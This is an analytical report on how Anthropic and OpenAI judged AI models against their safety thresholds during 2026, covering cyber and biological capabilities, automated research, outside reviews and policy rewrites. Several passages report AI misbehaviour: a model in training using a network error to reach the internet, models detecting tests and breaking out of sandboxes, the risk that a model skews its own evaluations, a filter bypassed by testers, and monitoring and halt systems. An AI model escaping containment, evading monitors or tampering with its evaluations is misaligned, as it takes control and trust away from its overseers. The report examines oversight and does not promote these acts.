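Anthropic first used this kind of precautionary designation in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft. It had not concluded that the model had reached the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the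 next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had begun to strengthen safeguards and expand testing in June 2025, as its models approached that level.

A precautionary designation lets a developer act without waiting for slow and expensive trials, but the developer still has to show that the model is below the next threshold up. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to confirm this whenever it moved a model to ASL-3. Precaution is much easier when the safeguards already exist, and Anthropic had not yet worked out those required for the next biological threshold, which concerned help to state weapons programmes.

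Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how the standard of proof can loosen at the higher threshold. The company had PhD-level experts use the model to plan how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Their plans averaged 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18, and Anthropic would have become concerned if the average had fallen to 1.8, well below that result. But the model also passed the lower marks on all six computational biology tasks, which no earlier Anthropic model had done. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted to "a substantial degree of uncertainty".

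A strict reader of version 2.2 could object that a company can't be substantially uncertain about something it has confirmed. Anthropic had also changed the threshold for the virus trial from 4.5 critical errors to 1.8 after consulting experts, so a model now has to be more helpful before it raises concern. This made no difference for Opus 4.6, which was far from both figures, but it could change the result for a later model.

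### GPT-6 Astra's 25 days of uncertainty

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how a precautionary designation can become a positive finding. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about. A model also reaches the Critical level if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a goal.

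On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that Astra had not yet been classified as Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still cited only "preliminary evidence" that the model "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI determined that Astra met it.

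Benchmarks supplied part of the new evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On this test, Astra took control of the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens.

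These benchmarks mostly measure how well a model exploits known flaws, whereas the definition concerns unknown ones. The flaws Astra found itself were more direct evidence. During the V8 test, it discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In assessments led by experts, it found further flaws in a hardened browser and built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page from reaching the rest of the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

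This is strong evidence that Astra could break into very well-protected software. It is weaker evidence that the model could do so in "many" critical systems, since OpenAI describes attacks on one browser engine, one browser and one operating system. The company hasn't published how many systems would count as "many", or how far the experts directed the model during their assessments, which affects whether it worked "without human intervention". The results may therefore not satisfy the threshold's wording, even if they are all accurate. But browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software, so it is reasonable to expect Astra could also attack easier targets.

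The 1 September verdict changed less in practice than its wording suggests, because OpenAI had already paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. The precautionary statement gave OpenAI 25 days to gather better evidence while it treated the model as potentially Critical. If it had waited for proof, it would have spent those days developing the model under its old security controls.

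### Significant help that did not count as a crossing

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers without its safeguards, but had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. The policy's wording allows both findings, although they sound contradictory.

The known-weapons threshold is met if a model gives significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. The other threshold concerns well-resourced teams and requires the model to replace scarce experts, so a model that only speeds up such a team meets neither threshold.

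Suppose a team with two leading specialists would need three years to develop a new weapon, and a model cuts this to eighteen months. The model has helped significantly but hasn't replaced the specialists. It would meet the threshold if a team without such specialists could use it to do the same work.

Anthropic's verdict is a fair reading of its own text, but the text leaves out a danger. Making every capable team twice as fast could increase the risk of an attack as much as making one more team capable. Version 2.2 covered this case more clearly, because its higher biological threshold concerned substantial help to state programmes with expert teams and included substantially speeding up existing processes as an example. A reader who applied that wording to Mythos 5 might well have reached the opposite verdict.

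### Judging Claude Opus 4.6 against an entry-level researcher

Anthropic has found it hardest to decide whether a model has met a threshold for automated AI research. Version 2.2 had two such thresholds. A model would reach the lower one if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". This is demanding because even a junior researcher has to manage weeks of loosely defined work, and a model that completes short tasks well may not be able to do that.

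Anthropic had set cutoff scores on automated tests so that it could clear any model that scored below them. Opus 4.6 reached most of these cutoffs.

| Test | Mark | Opus 4.6's result |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 100 times faster | 190 times, or 427 times with an experimental scaffold |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Self-contained research tasks | Score of 0.60 | 0.61 |
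| Difficult software faults | 22.5 of 45 solved | 21.2 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language (complex cases) | 90% correct | 66% |

Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up on the first test, so the best result represented more than a week of skilled work. The difference between the two scaffolds also suggested that better tools could bring out much more of the model's ability. The company concluded that these tests could no longer rule out that the model had met the threshold, and it based its determination mainly on a survey of its staff.

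In the survey, 16 technical employees judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to its tools. Eleven thought this was unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, which brought the final count to zero out of 16.

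The employees also said the model had trouble managing week-long tasks by itself, revising its plans when it learned something new, and keeping track of large codebases. They estimated that it raised their own productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Such a wide range suggests that their work was very different or that they were guessing.

Anthropic called its case that the model had not crossed the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model". It thought models in the near future would very probably be able to cross it.

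### Whether the process was breaking down

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the survey more closely, with access to its questions. The most reassuring answer an employee could choose was that replacement was unlikely, defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would therefore all have chosen that answer. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

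Anthropic followed up only with the five people who had given worrying answers, not the other eleven, so the follow-up could only move the result in one direction. Some of the eleven might also have changed their minds if asked. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question again, so an accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not give a direct answer.

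METR also disputed that the survey implied low risk. AI systems might run all the experiments and write all the code while people still chose the research directions. Progress could then speed up enormously even though no researcher had been fully replaced.

Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research by Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that anyone had automated a dangerous field of research with it. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. The low-risk verdict was supposed to justify releasing the model, but some of the best evidence for it became available only after the release.

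thezvi, whose author is Zvi Mowshowitz, thought Anthropic was right to release the model with ASL-3 protections, but wrote that the company's process "is breaking down" and was not on track to give reliable answers for Claude Opus 5. In an earlier post, thezvi complained that the company was "relying on vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions", though he considered every other developer's system worse. He also pointed out that AISI had only three working days to test an early snapshot of the model.

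Anthropic's own description supports much of this criticism. The company had run out of useful tests, had not set a limit beforehand on the number of worried employees, and had used Opus 4.6 to debug the evaluation software and analyse the results under time pressure. Anthropic didn't believe the model had interfered, but acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it.

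Anthropic's best defence of its judgment that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold is that an error would have changed little. A model over that threshold needed ASL-3 security and a written case that its developer had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals. Anthropic met most of these requirements anyway, since Opus 4.6 already had the security and the company, unsure of its verdict, prepared a report to the required standard. The same defence wouldn't work for the higher threshold in version 2.2, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, because crossing it required much stronger security that Anthropic had not yet specified in detail.

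### The present threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has since replaced the entry-level researcher with a much larger comparison. Under version 3.4, the threshold can be met in two ways.

| Route | What has to be true | What it is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Models could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | The present staff, at up to five times their cost |
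| Acceleration | AI progress is at least twice as fast, and it is plausible that automation is a substantial cause | The pace without significant help from AI |

If the research staff cost $1 billion a year, models would have to do the whole job for no more than $5 billion a year to meet the substitution test. A model that could do it for $6 billion would fall short, but cutting its price by a sixth would put it over the threshold, even if the model itself hadn't changed.

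The substitution test is hard to meet because it requires models to "fully" substitute for the staff. If AI did 95% of the work almost instantly and people did the remaining 5% at their old speed, projects could finish up to 20 times as fast, provided nothing else delayed them, but the test would still not be met. The acceleration test is meant to cover such cases, so it also addresses METR's objection to looking only for full automation.

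In Anthropic's example of two years' progress in one, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

two normal years: 9 × 9 = 81

Gains multiply from year to year, so progress would count as doubled only if one year brought an 81-fold gain, equal to two years at the usual 9-fold. An 18-fold gain, though twice the usual figure, would be only about a third more progress than usual.

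A substantial part of the acceleration must also plausibly be due to automation. Anthropic excludes gains from hiring more people or buying more computers, so some ways of reaching 81 would not count.

| Gain in computing power | Gain in efficiency | Total | Source of the extra progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 9 times | None, since this is a normal year |
| 27 times | 3 times | 81 times | Entirely more computing power |
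| 9 times | 9 times | 81 times | Half computing power, half better algorithms |
| 3 times | 27 times | 81 times | Entirely better algorithms |

If computing power keeps growing at its normal rate, automated research has to produce a 27-fold gain in efficiency in one year, which would normally take three years of algorithmic progress. This helps explain why doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough, since that may not even make algorithmic progress twice as fast.

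Anthropic has to determine that progress has doubled or that it expects progress to double, but automation only has to be a plausible cause. The lower standard for causation is sensible, because nobody can rerun a year of research without AI to see what would have happened. But version 3.4 doesn't repeat the old rule that a model counts as over the threshold if the company can't show otherwise, so this threshold now applies only if Anthropic concludes that it has been met.

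### The choice of baseline

To meet Anthropic's threshold, current progress has to be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant contributions from AI. It also has to be twice the fastest pace the company has observed without such contributions, over at least three generations of models.

Suppose progress on some index was once 10 points a year. Research then gets harder and would produce only 4 points a year without AI, but AI adds another 6. Progress is 2.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that this would not meet the threshold. It wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and in this case the trend might just continue. The reasoning fits that purpose, but it means that AI could be responsible for most of a company's progress without meeting the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges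 that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The observed pace is also open to dispute because it depends on which years are measured. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that the best score has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. Neither Epoch nor Anthropic has applied this finding to Anthropic's threshold, so the following calculation is only an illustration. It treats the industry's best score as a measure of Anthropic's own progress and assumes an earlier pace of 10 points a year.

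| Baseline period | Baseline pace | Pace needed for a doubling | Pace since April 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 10 points a year | 20 | 19 | 1.9 times, nearly a doubling |
| Since April 2024 | 19 points a year | 38 | 19 | 1.0 times, no acceleration |

The same scores put the company just short of the threshold or nowhere near it, depending on the baseline. The right baseline depends on when AI began to contribute significantly to AI research. Someone who thinks this happened in early 2024 has to exclude the faster years and use the low baseline, which makes the threshold easier to reach. Someone who thinks it happened much later can include some of those years, which nearly doubles the pace required.

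The attribution clause limits how far a reader can exploit this. Anyone who uses the earlier baseline also has to argue that automation was plausibly a substantial cause of the 2024 speed-up. This is hard to argue because the AI tools of early 2024 were weak by later standards, and the arrival of models that reason step by step, developed mostly by people, could also explain the speed-up. If automation wasn't a substantial cause, the faster years count as progress without significant help from AI and become the baseline. The clause thus combines two disputes into one about how much AI contributed and when.

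Version 2.2 avoided the choice of years by fixing the baseline for its higher threshold at the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic estimated that pace as a 35-fold gain a year from computing power, better algorithms and improvements after training, so two years' progress in one would have been a gain of roughly 1,000 times. Against that baseline, an 81-fold gain in a year is only about 1.2 years of progress. Without the improvements after training, which the newer example also leaves out, the old baseline falls to about 12-fold a year and the 81-fold gain is worth about 1.8 years. The 9-fold figure is only an example, not an estimate, but the comparison shows how much the result depends on what the baseline includes.

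Like any fixed baseline, this one could go out of date. If human researchers had doubled the pace by 2025 without any help from AI, that would have counted as a dramatic acceleration under the old threshold. Under the new one, the baseline would rise instead, but Anthropic would decide which years to include in it.

### Verdicts from June to November 2026

For most of 2026, Anthropic could conclude that its models had not met the threshold without settling the baseline. In June, it found that Mythos 5 was well below the level of its human engineers and that the model's abilities were on the expected trend. METR's testing supported that conclusion. In July, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold and was not close to substituting for its research staff. In September, it found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was also well below the level of its researchers and engineers.

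These verdicts only partly address thezvi's concern about Opus 5. Anthropic was more confident than it had been about Opus 4.6, but it now compared the model with the whole research staff instead of a single junior researcher. A stronger model can be further from a threshold if the threshold has risen by more than the model has improved.

Deciding whether the threshold had been met became much harder in November. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026), the two models were Anthropic's first release since METR's report of 5 November, which estimated the acceleration at about twofold. Anthropic then said in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that the threshold had not been met, but said in a filing a day later that it had.

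Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes abilities that would have been hard to imagine in a replacement for a junior researcher. During testing, the two models, which share the same underlying system, turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours. But single achievements are weak evidence of whether a model could replace a whole research staff. Low scores would also need careful interpretation, because the new models suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

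In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted Anthropic's verdict that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the novel-weapons threshold, but he rejected its verdict on the automated-research threshold in a section headed "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

The two November verdicts can both be true, because the acceleration test applies to the pace of progress, not to any single model. A released model may contribute little to that pace if the company already uses stronger ones internally. A system card is therefore the wrong place to check whether the company has met the threshold. Someone who read only the Mythos 5.2 card would have concluded that Anthropic was still below it.

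### Who can contest a verdict

Anthropic's employees can challenge a decision about a threshold before outsiders hear about it. At least 200 of them receive the full Risk Reports, and staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. The company is not allowed to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These measures make a poorly supported decision harder to hide, though they don't let employees overturn it.

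Outside reviewers can publish their disagreement. After reviewing the February report, METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey, so the review probably improved the public account. But METR began its official review on 6 March and delivered its final versions on 27 April, more than two months after Opus 4.6 went on sale. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. It didn't, and it removed nothing, but METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redacting sensitive information.

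Version 3.4 strengthens the position of outside reviewers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them, and they must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They may publish their criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days.

But Anthropic has to commission an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a Risk Report has significant redactions and covers a model that the company has concluded is over the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic wrongly decides that a model is below the threshold, only a request from the trust would require the review that might catch the mistake.

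The policy ties this requirement to a model, but the November filing was about the company's rate of progress. Anthropic could argue that it has met the threshold without any particular model crossing it. The trust could settle the matter by requesting a review anyway.

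## What a met threshold requires, and what happens when the rule is rewritten

After deciding that a model has reached a capability threshold, a developer can reassess the risks, add safeguards, restrict access to the model, or halt development. Here, a response is binding if the developer promised it in advance. Most of these promises are conditional, and the developer can rewrite them.

### Which responses are binding

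| Response | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess the risks | Required in each Risk Report | Required before release |
| Add safeguards | Required up to the level the company has set for itself | Required before release at High, and during development at Critical |
| Restrict release | Required for help with weapons, through filters and access controls | Required until the safeguards are sufficient |
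| Halt development | Required only in two situations that depend on competitors | Required at Critical for work without sufficient safeguards |

OpenAI's framework is the stricter of the two as written, because its Critical level applies even to models OpenAI does not plan to release. But the company's leadership decides which safeguards are sufficient, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

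Google DeepMind's current framework, version 3.1, already calls for a response at its Tracked Capability Levels. When the company introduced version 3 in September 2025, it said it would review a safety case before releasing a model that had reached a critical level. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Anthropic promises to delay development only for models over its threshold for automated AI research, and only in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic must then match their protections. Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind. In other cases, the company says it would "strongly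 consider" pausing but doesn't commit to it.

California requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, but both companies have written separate documents to meet their legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices beyond what the law requires. The policy that contains a company's best-known thresholds may therefore not be the one a regulator can enforce.

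### What happened to Astra

When OpenAI issued its precautionary statement on 7 August 2026, it paused any work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. According to Help Net Security, these were isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, stronger protection and encryption of the model's weights, and more monitoring.

OpenAI also required a new monitoring system whenever Astra used tools. According to Constantin, the system checks the model's internal activity at every token and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. OpenAI made the system mandatory for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

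On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release and was still holding back its largest planned run. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that a significant number of research projects on Astra and cybersecurity remained paused. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not resume this work until it met the new requirements, however long that took.

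OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, after the tightest restrictions. It had restarted its largest run on 28 August, and it began releasing Astra on 3 September. The first users were a limited set of organisations, and OpenAI planned to add paying ChatGPT customers and software developers within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities.

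The framework allows a developer to release a model even two days after declaring it Critical, if the safeguards are good enough. The public's protection therefore depends on the filters that keep ordinary users from using Astra's full abilities. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute had found a way around the corresponding filters on GPT-5.5 in six hours. A similar failure would matter more with Astra, because its filters hold back a more dangerous ability.

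OpenAI's next halt followed an incident and did not depend on a new threshold verdict. On 20 September, a model in training used a network configuration error to get limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because meeting the company's safety standards required more time.

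OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room that can stop a research job within 35 seconds. Before a model produces an answer, the software running it checks whether Control Room allows the request. If Control Room fails, the software blocks all requests from research on the most advanced models. This makes a halt much easier to carry out, but someone still has to decide when one is necessary, or set the rules by which a monitoring model can trigger one.

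### What Anthropic's version 3.0 changed

Anthropic had specified two of its AI Safety Levels, ASL-2 and ASL-3, in detail but left the higher ones largely undefined. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, uses these labels only for protections that already exist. For future models, it recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, but it does not list in advance which controls would be enough.

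The rewrite also separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table gives the current version of both.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What a strong argument should show |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
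| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | The same for well-resourced teams |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, the company's monitoring and the overall risk | AI systems will not carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a catastrophe |
| Automated research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical AI development, test the models' alignment, and improve the search for jailbreaks | Neither leading states, nor malicious insiders, nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

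The two columns differ most for automated research. Anthropic's plan consists largely of projects and reports, whereas the recommendation would probably require SL4, the research organisation RAND's term for a security standard that protects model weights against theft by states. The recommended controls would also have to restrain the company's own chief executive. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations unilaterally.

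Version 3.0 also removed the entry-level researcher threshold, along with its requirement to write a case about the risks from misaligned goals. GovAI notes that Anthropic's Risk Reports may cover some of the same material.

The most disputed change was to the pause commitment. Anthropic had described its policy as a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped this language, but the promise had always had exceptions. The first policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. From the second version onward, a footnote also let it lower its protections if another developer was passing or about to pass a threshold without equivalent measures.

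The old policy started from strong protections and allowed exceptions if competitors were careless. The new one starts from weaker protections and adds stronger ones if competitors do the same or Anthropic has a clear lead. Competitors' behaviour affects the result under both policies, but under the new one a company that does nothing ends up with the weaker protections.

### Anthropic's reasons

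Anthropic gives competition as its main reason. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also argues that one company may be unable to achieve the highest levels of protection, citing RAND's judgement that SL5, a standard meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible".

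Anthropic's other main reason, given in its explanation of version 3.0, is that it found preset capability levels to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so those tests no longer supported a strong argument in either direction. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

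Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Being unable to rule out a crossing was enough reason for Anthropic to add its own safeguards, but it was a weak argument for action by anyone else.

Ambiguity is a good reason to replace fixed tests with a broader argument about risk, but a poor reason to drop a pause commitment, since the old policy already required Anthropic to treat a model as over the threshold if it couldn't show otherwise. The case for dropping the pause rests on competition and the cost of the highest protections.

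GovAI also describes an argument that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one could have forced it to adopt very expensive protections or stop. The cost formula for verdicts shows how a stricter required response can delay a declaration. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should act once it thinks a crossing is 5% likely. If a mandatory pause makes a false alarm five times as bad as before, the same developer would wait until the probability was 21%.

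### The critics' case and GovAI's assessment

In a list of grievances quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that Anthropic no longer commits to slow or stop if it cannot provide enough assurance about risk. He also objects that the separate framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance has no binding provisions on the internal use of models. Dario Amodei replied with examples of costly choices the company had made for safety, including its strict biological filters and a delay to Mythos, and thezvi accepts that these were costly. They show that Anthropic sometimes acts against its commercial interest, but they don't replace a commitment about what it will do in the future.

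Some critics of the rewrite also object to the race itself. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written news item, reports that the Future of Life Institute condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. For these critics, a policy that lets the company continue because others are continuing is part of the problem.

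Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who assessed the changes for GovAI, viewed them negatively at first but more favourably as they studied them. They still think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They doubt that a report of unacceptable risk would signal danger as credibly as a pause if Anthropic deployed the model anyway. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

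But Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. In their view, the company could have kept its promise to pause and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option because using the escape clause would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot.

They also value the transparency of the Risk Reports and of the new Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals that outsiders can check. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its weapons filters on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. It compared the system with participants in its bug bounty programmes, who earn rewards for finding such flaws. But Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result, which illustrates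 GovAI's complaint that the company still judges its own work.

GovAI also argued that if Anthropic's problem was competition, the company should push harder for regulation. Amodei's November proposal for mandatory testing and limits on the pace of development partly answers this. If such a law passed, Anthropic would no longer need to fall behind to keep its promise.

### An outside review that depends on Anthropic's own verdict

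Unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests an outside review, version 3.4 requires one only when a Risk Report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that Anthropic has placed over the threshold for automated research. A report is significantly redacted if the public version omits so much important information that readers can't meaningfully judge the company's conclusions.

The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each decide that a report meets this description. The other condition depends on what Anthropic itself concludes about the model. The trust has had the power to request a review regardless of that conclusion only since April 2026.

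The rule gives reviewers good access once it applies. Anthropic can withhold only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. But since July, it can give different sections to different reviewers, so it need not show the whole argument to anyone outside the company. Executives normally approve the report before it goes to the board and the trust, and reviewers receive it up to a week after those bodies do. The review can therefore expose a bad decision but is unlikely to prevent one.

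A review can matter most when the company thinks it is still below the threshold, as Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows. The public version put the acceleration of the company's research at less than twofold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

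METR had seen the private version, and Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the figures in it. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet reached the threshold. Anthropic had not declared that it had crossed the threshold, which would have made a review compulsory, but it had invited METR to examine its data anyway.

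It would be better to trigger a review when it is unclear whether the threshold has been met. Anthropic could require one whenever its estimate came within a stated distance of the threshold, for example at 1.5 times the baseline pace. This would lead to more reviews, some of them unnecessary, but it would bring in outsiders while the company was still deciding.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. It said the changes were part of a wider tightening of standards, not just a response to the break-in at Hugging Face.

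OpenAI published the previous rewrite just 67 days after saying, in a notice dated 7 February 2025, that it was revising its thresholds and safeguards (OpenAI, 2025). According to Fortune, the company had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium risk", but would now consider releasing high-risk models with appropriate safeguards. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI judged risk after safeguards, so the practical change may have been smaller than the labels suggest.

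thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, criticised the 2025 version for downgrading or excluding important risk areas, and warned that its list of changes was incomplete. This is a problem even for readers who support the changes. If a company doesn't list everything it has removed, outsiders have to compare the two texts themselves to discover what it no longer promises.

As of late November 2026, more than three months after the announcement, no replacement for version 2 is known to have appeared. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, does describe new working procedures. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access, monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape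 their isolation.

These procedures appear stricter than before, but readers can't tell from them which thresholds the new framework will contain. OpenAI also says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves unclear when review is required. Until OpenAI publishes the new framework, outsiders have to judge the company by the 2025 framework and by what it says it does now.

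### Learning from evidence or moving the line

A developer that changes a threshold when a model comes close to it may have learned that the threshold was badly designed, or it may be avoiding a response it promised when the danger seemed far away. Both explanations can be true of the same revision. Some evidence helps distinguish them: when the revision was made, what reasons the developer published, whether outsiders approved it, and whether the developer still applies the old rule to the current model.

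Several of Anthropic's changes came at convenient times. In May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 security standard to a model, it narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, it dropped the entry-level researcher threshold shortly after struggling to show that Claude Opus 4.6 was below it. It changed the novel-weapons threshold on 26 May, weeks before announcing that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed it.

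Changing a threshold as a model approaches it justifies suspicion but doesn't prove bad faith. Developers learn most about a threshold when a model gets close, because they don't have to decide what its words mean until then. If nobody could change the rule at that point, any early mistakes in it would remain. The risk of abuse is lower if the developer announces a change before it knows the next model's results.

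Good reasons for rewriting a threshold are specific enough to check, and they explain the change the company actually made. In 2025, Anthropic argued that its biological threshold concerned large numbers of users, who were more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak than through a stolen model. Outsiders can test that argument against evidence about jailbreaks and theft. The only reason in the changelog for May 2026 is that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern", which could justify almost any revision. In August, after the verdict on Mythos 5, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devoted a section to the change.

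Outside approval would help most when a revision weakens a promise. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose approval isn't required. Anthropic and OpenAI can each change their own voluntary policies without a regulator's permission.

The most informative safeguard, which takes little extra work, is for the developer to publish two verdicts on the first model after a revision, one under the old wording and one under the new. If the verdicts agree, the revision made no immediate difference. If only the old rule would have required stronger protections, the developer has to explain publicly why those protections are unnecessary.

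OpenAI designated Astra Critical under its existing framework while it worked on a replacement. This is good evidence that the August announcement was not meant to avoid that designation. It doesn't show that the replacement will be as strict, so the same test should apply to the first model assessed under the new framework.

A second verdict on Mythos 5, under the old threshold in version 3.0, would have been especially useful because it would have shown whether the revision changed the outcome. Version 3.0 covered significant help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic found that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which seems to meet the old requirement for help. But version 3.0 also required weapons with the potential for damage far beyond COVID-19, whereas the new threshold includes damage comparable to COVID-19. The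 revision therefore made the requirement for help harder to meet and the requirement for damage easier.

In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research, even though its July clarification had made the threshold harder to meet. This is the best evidence against the view that the company simply moves the threshold whenever a model approaches it. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, citing Gizmodo, the declaration came nine days before the company's shares were due to start trading.

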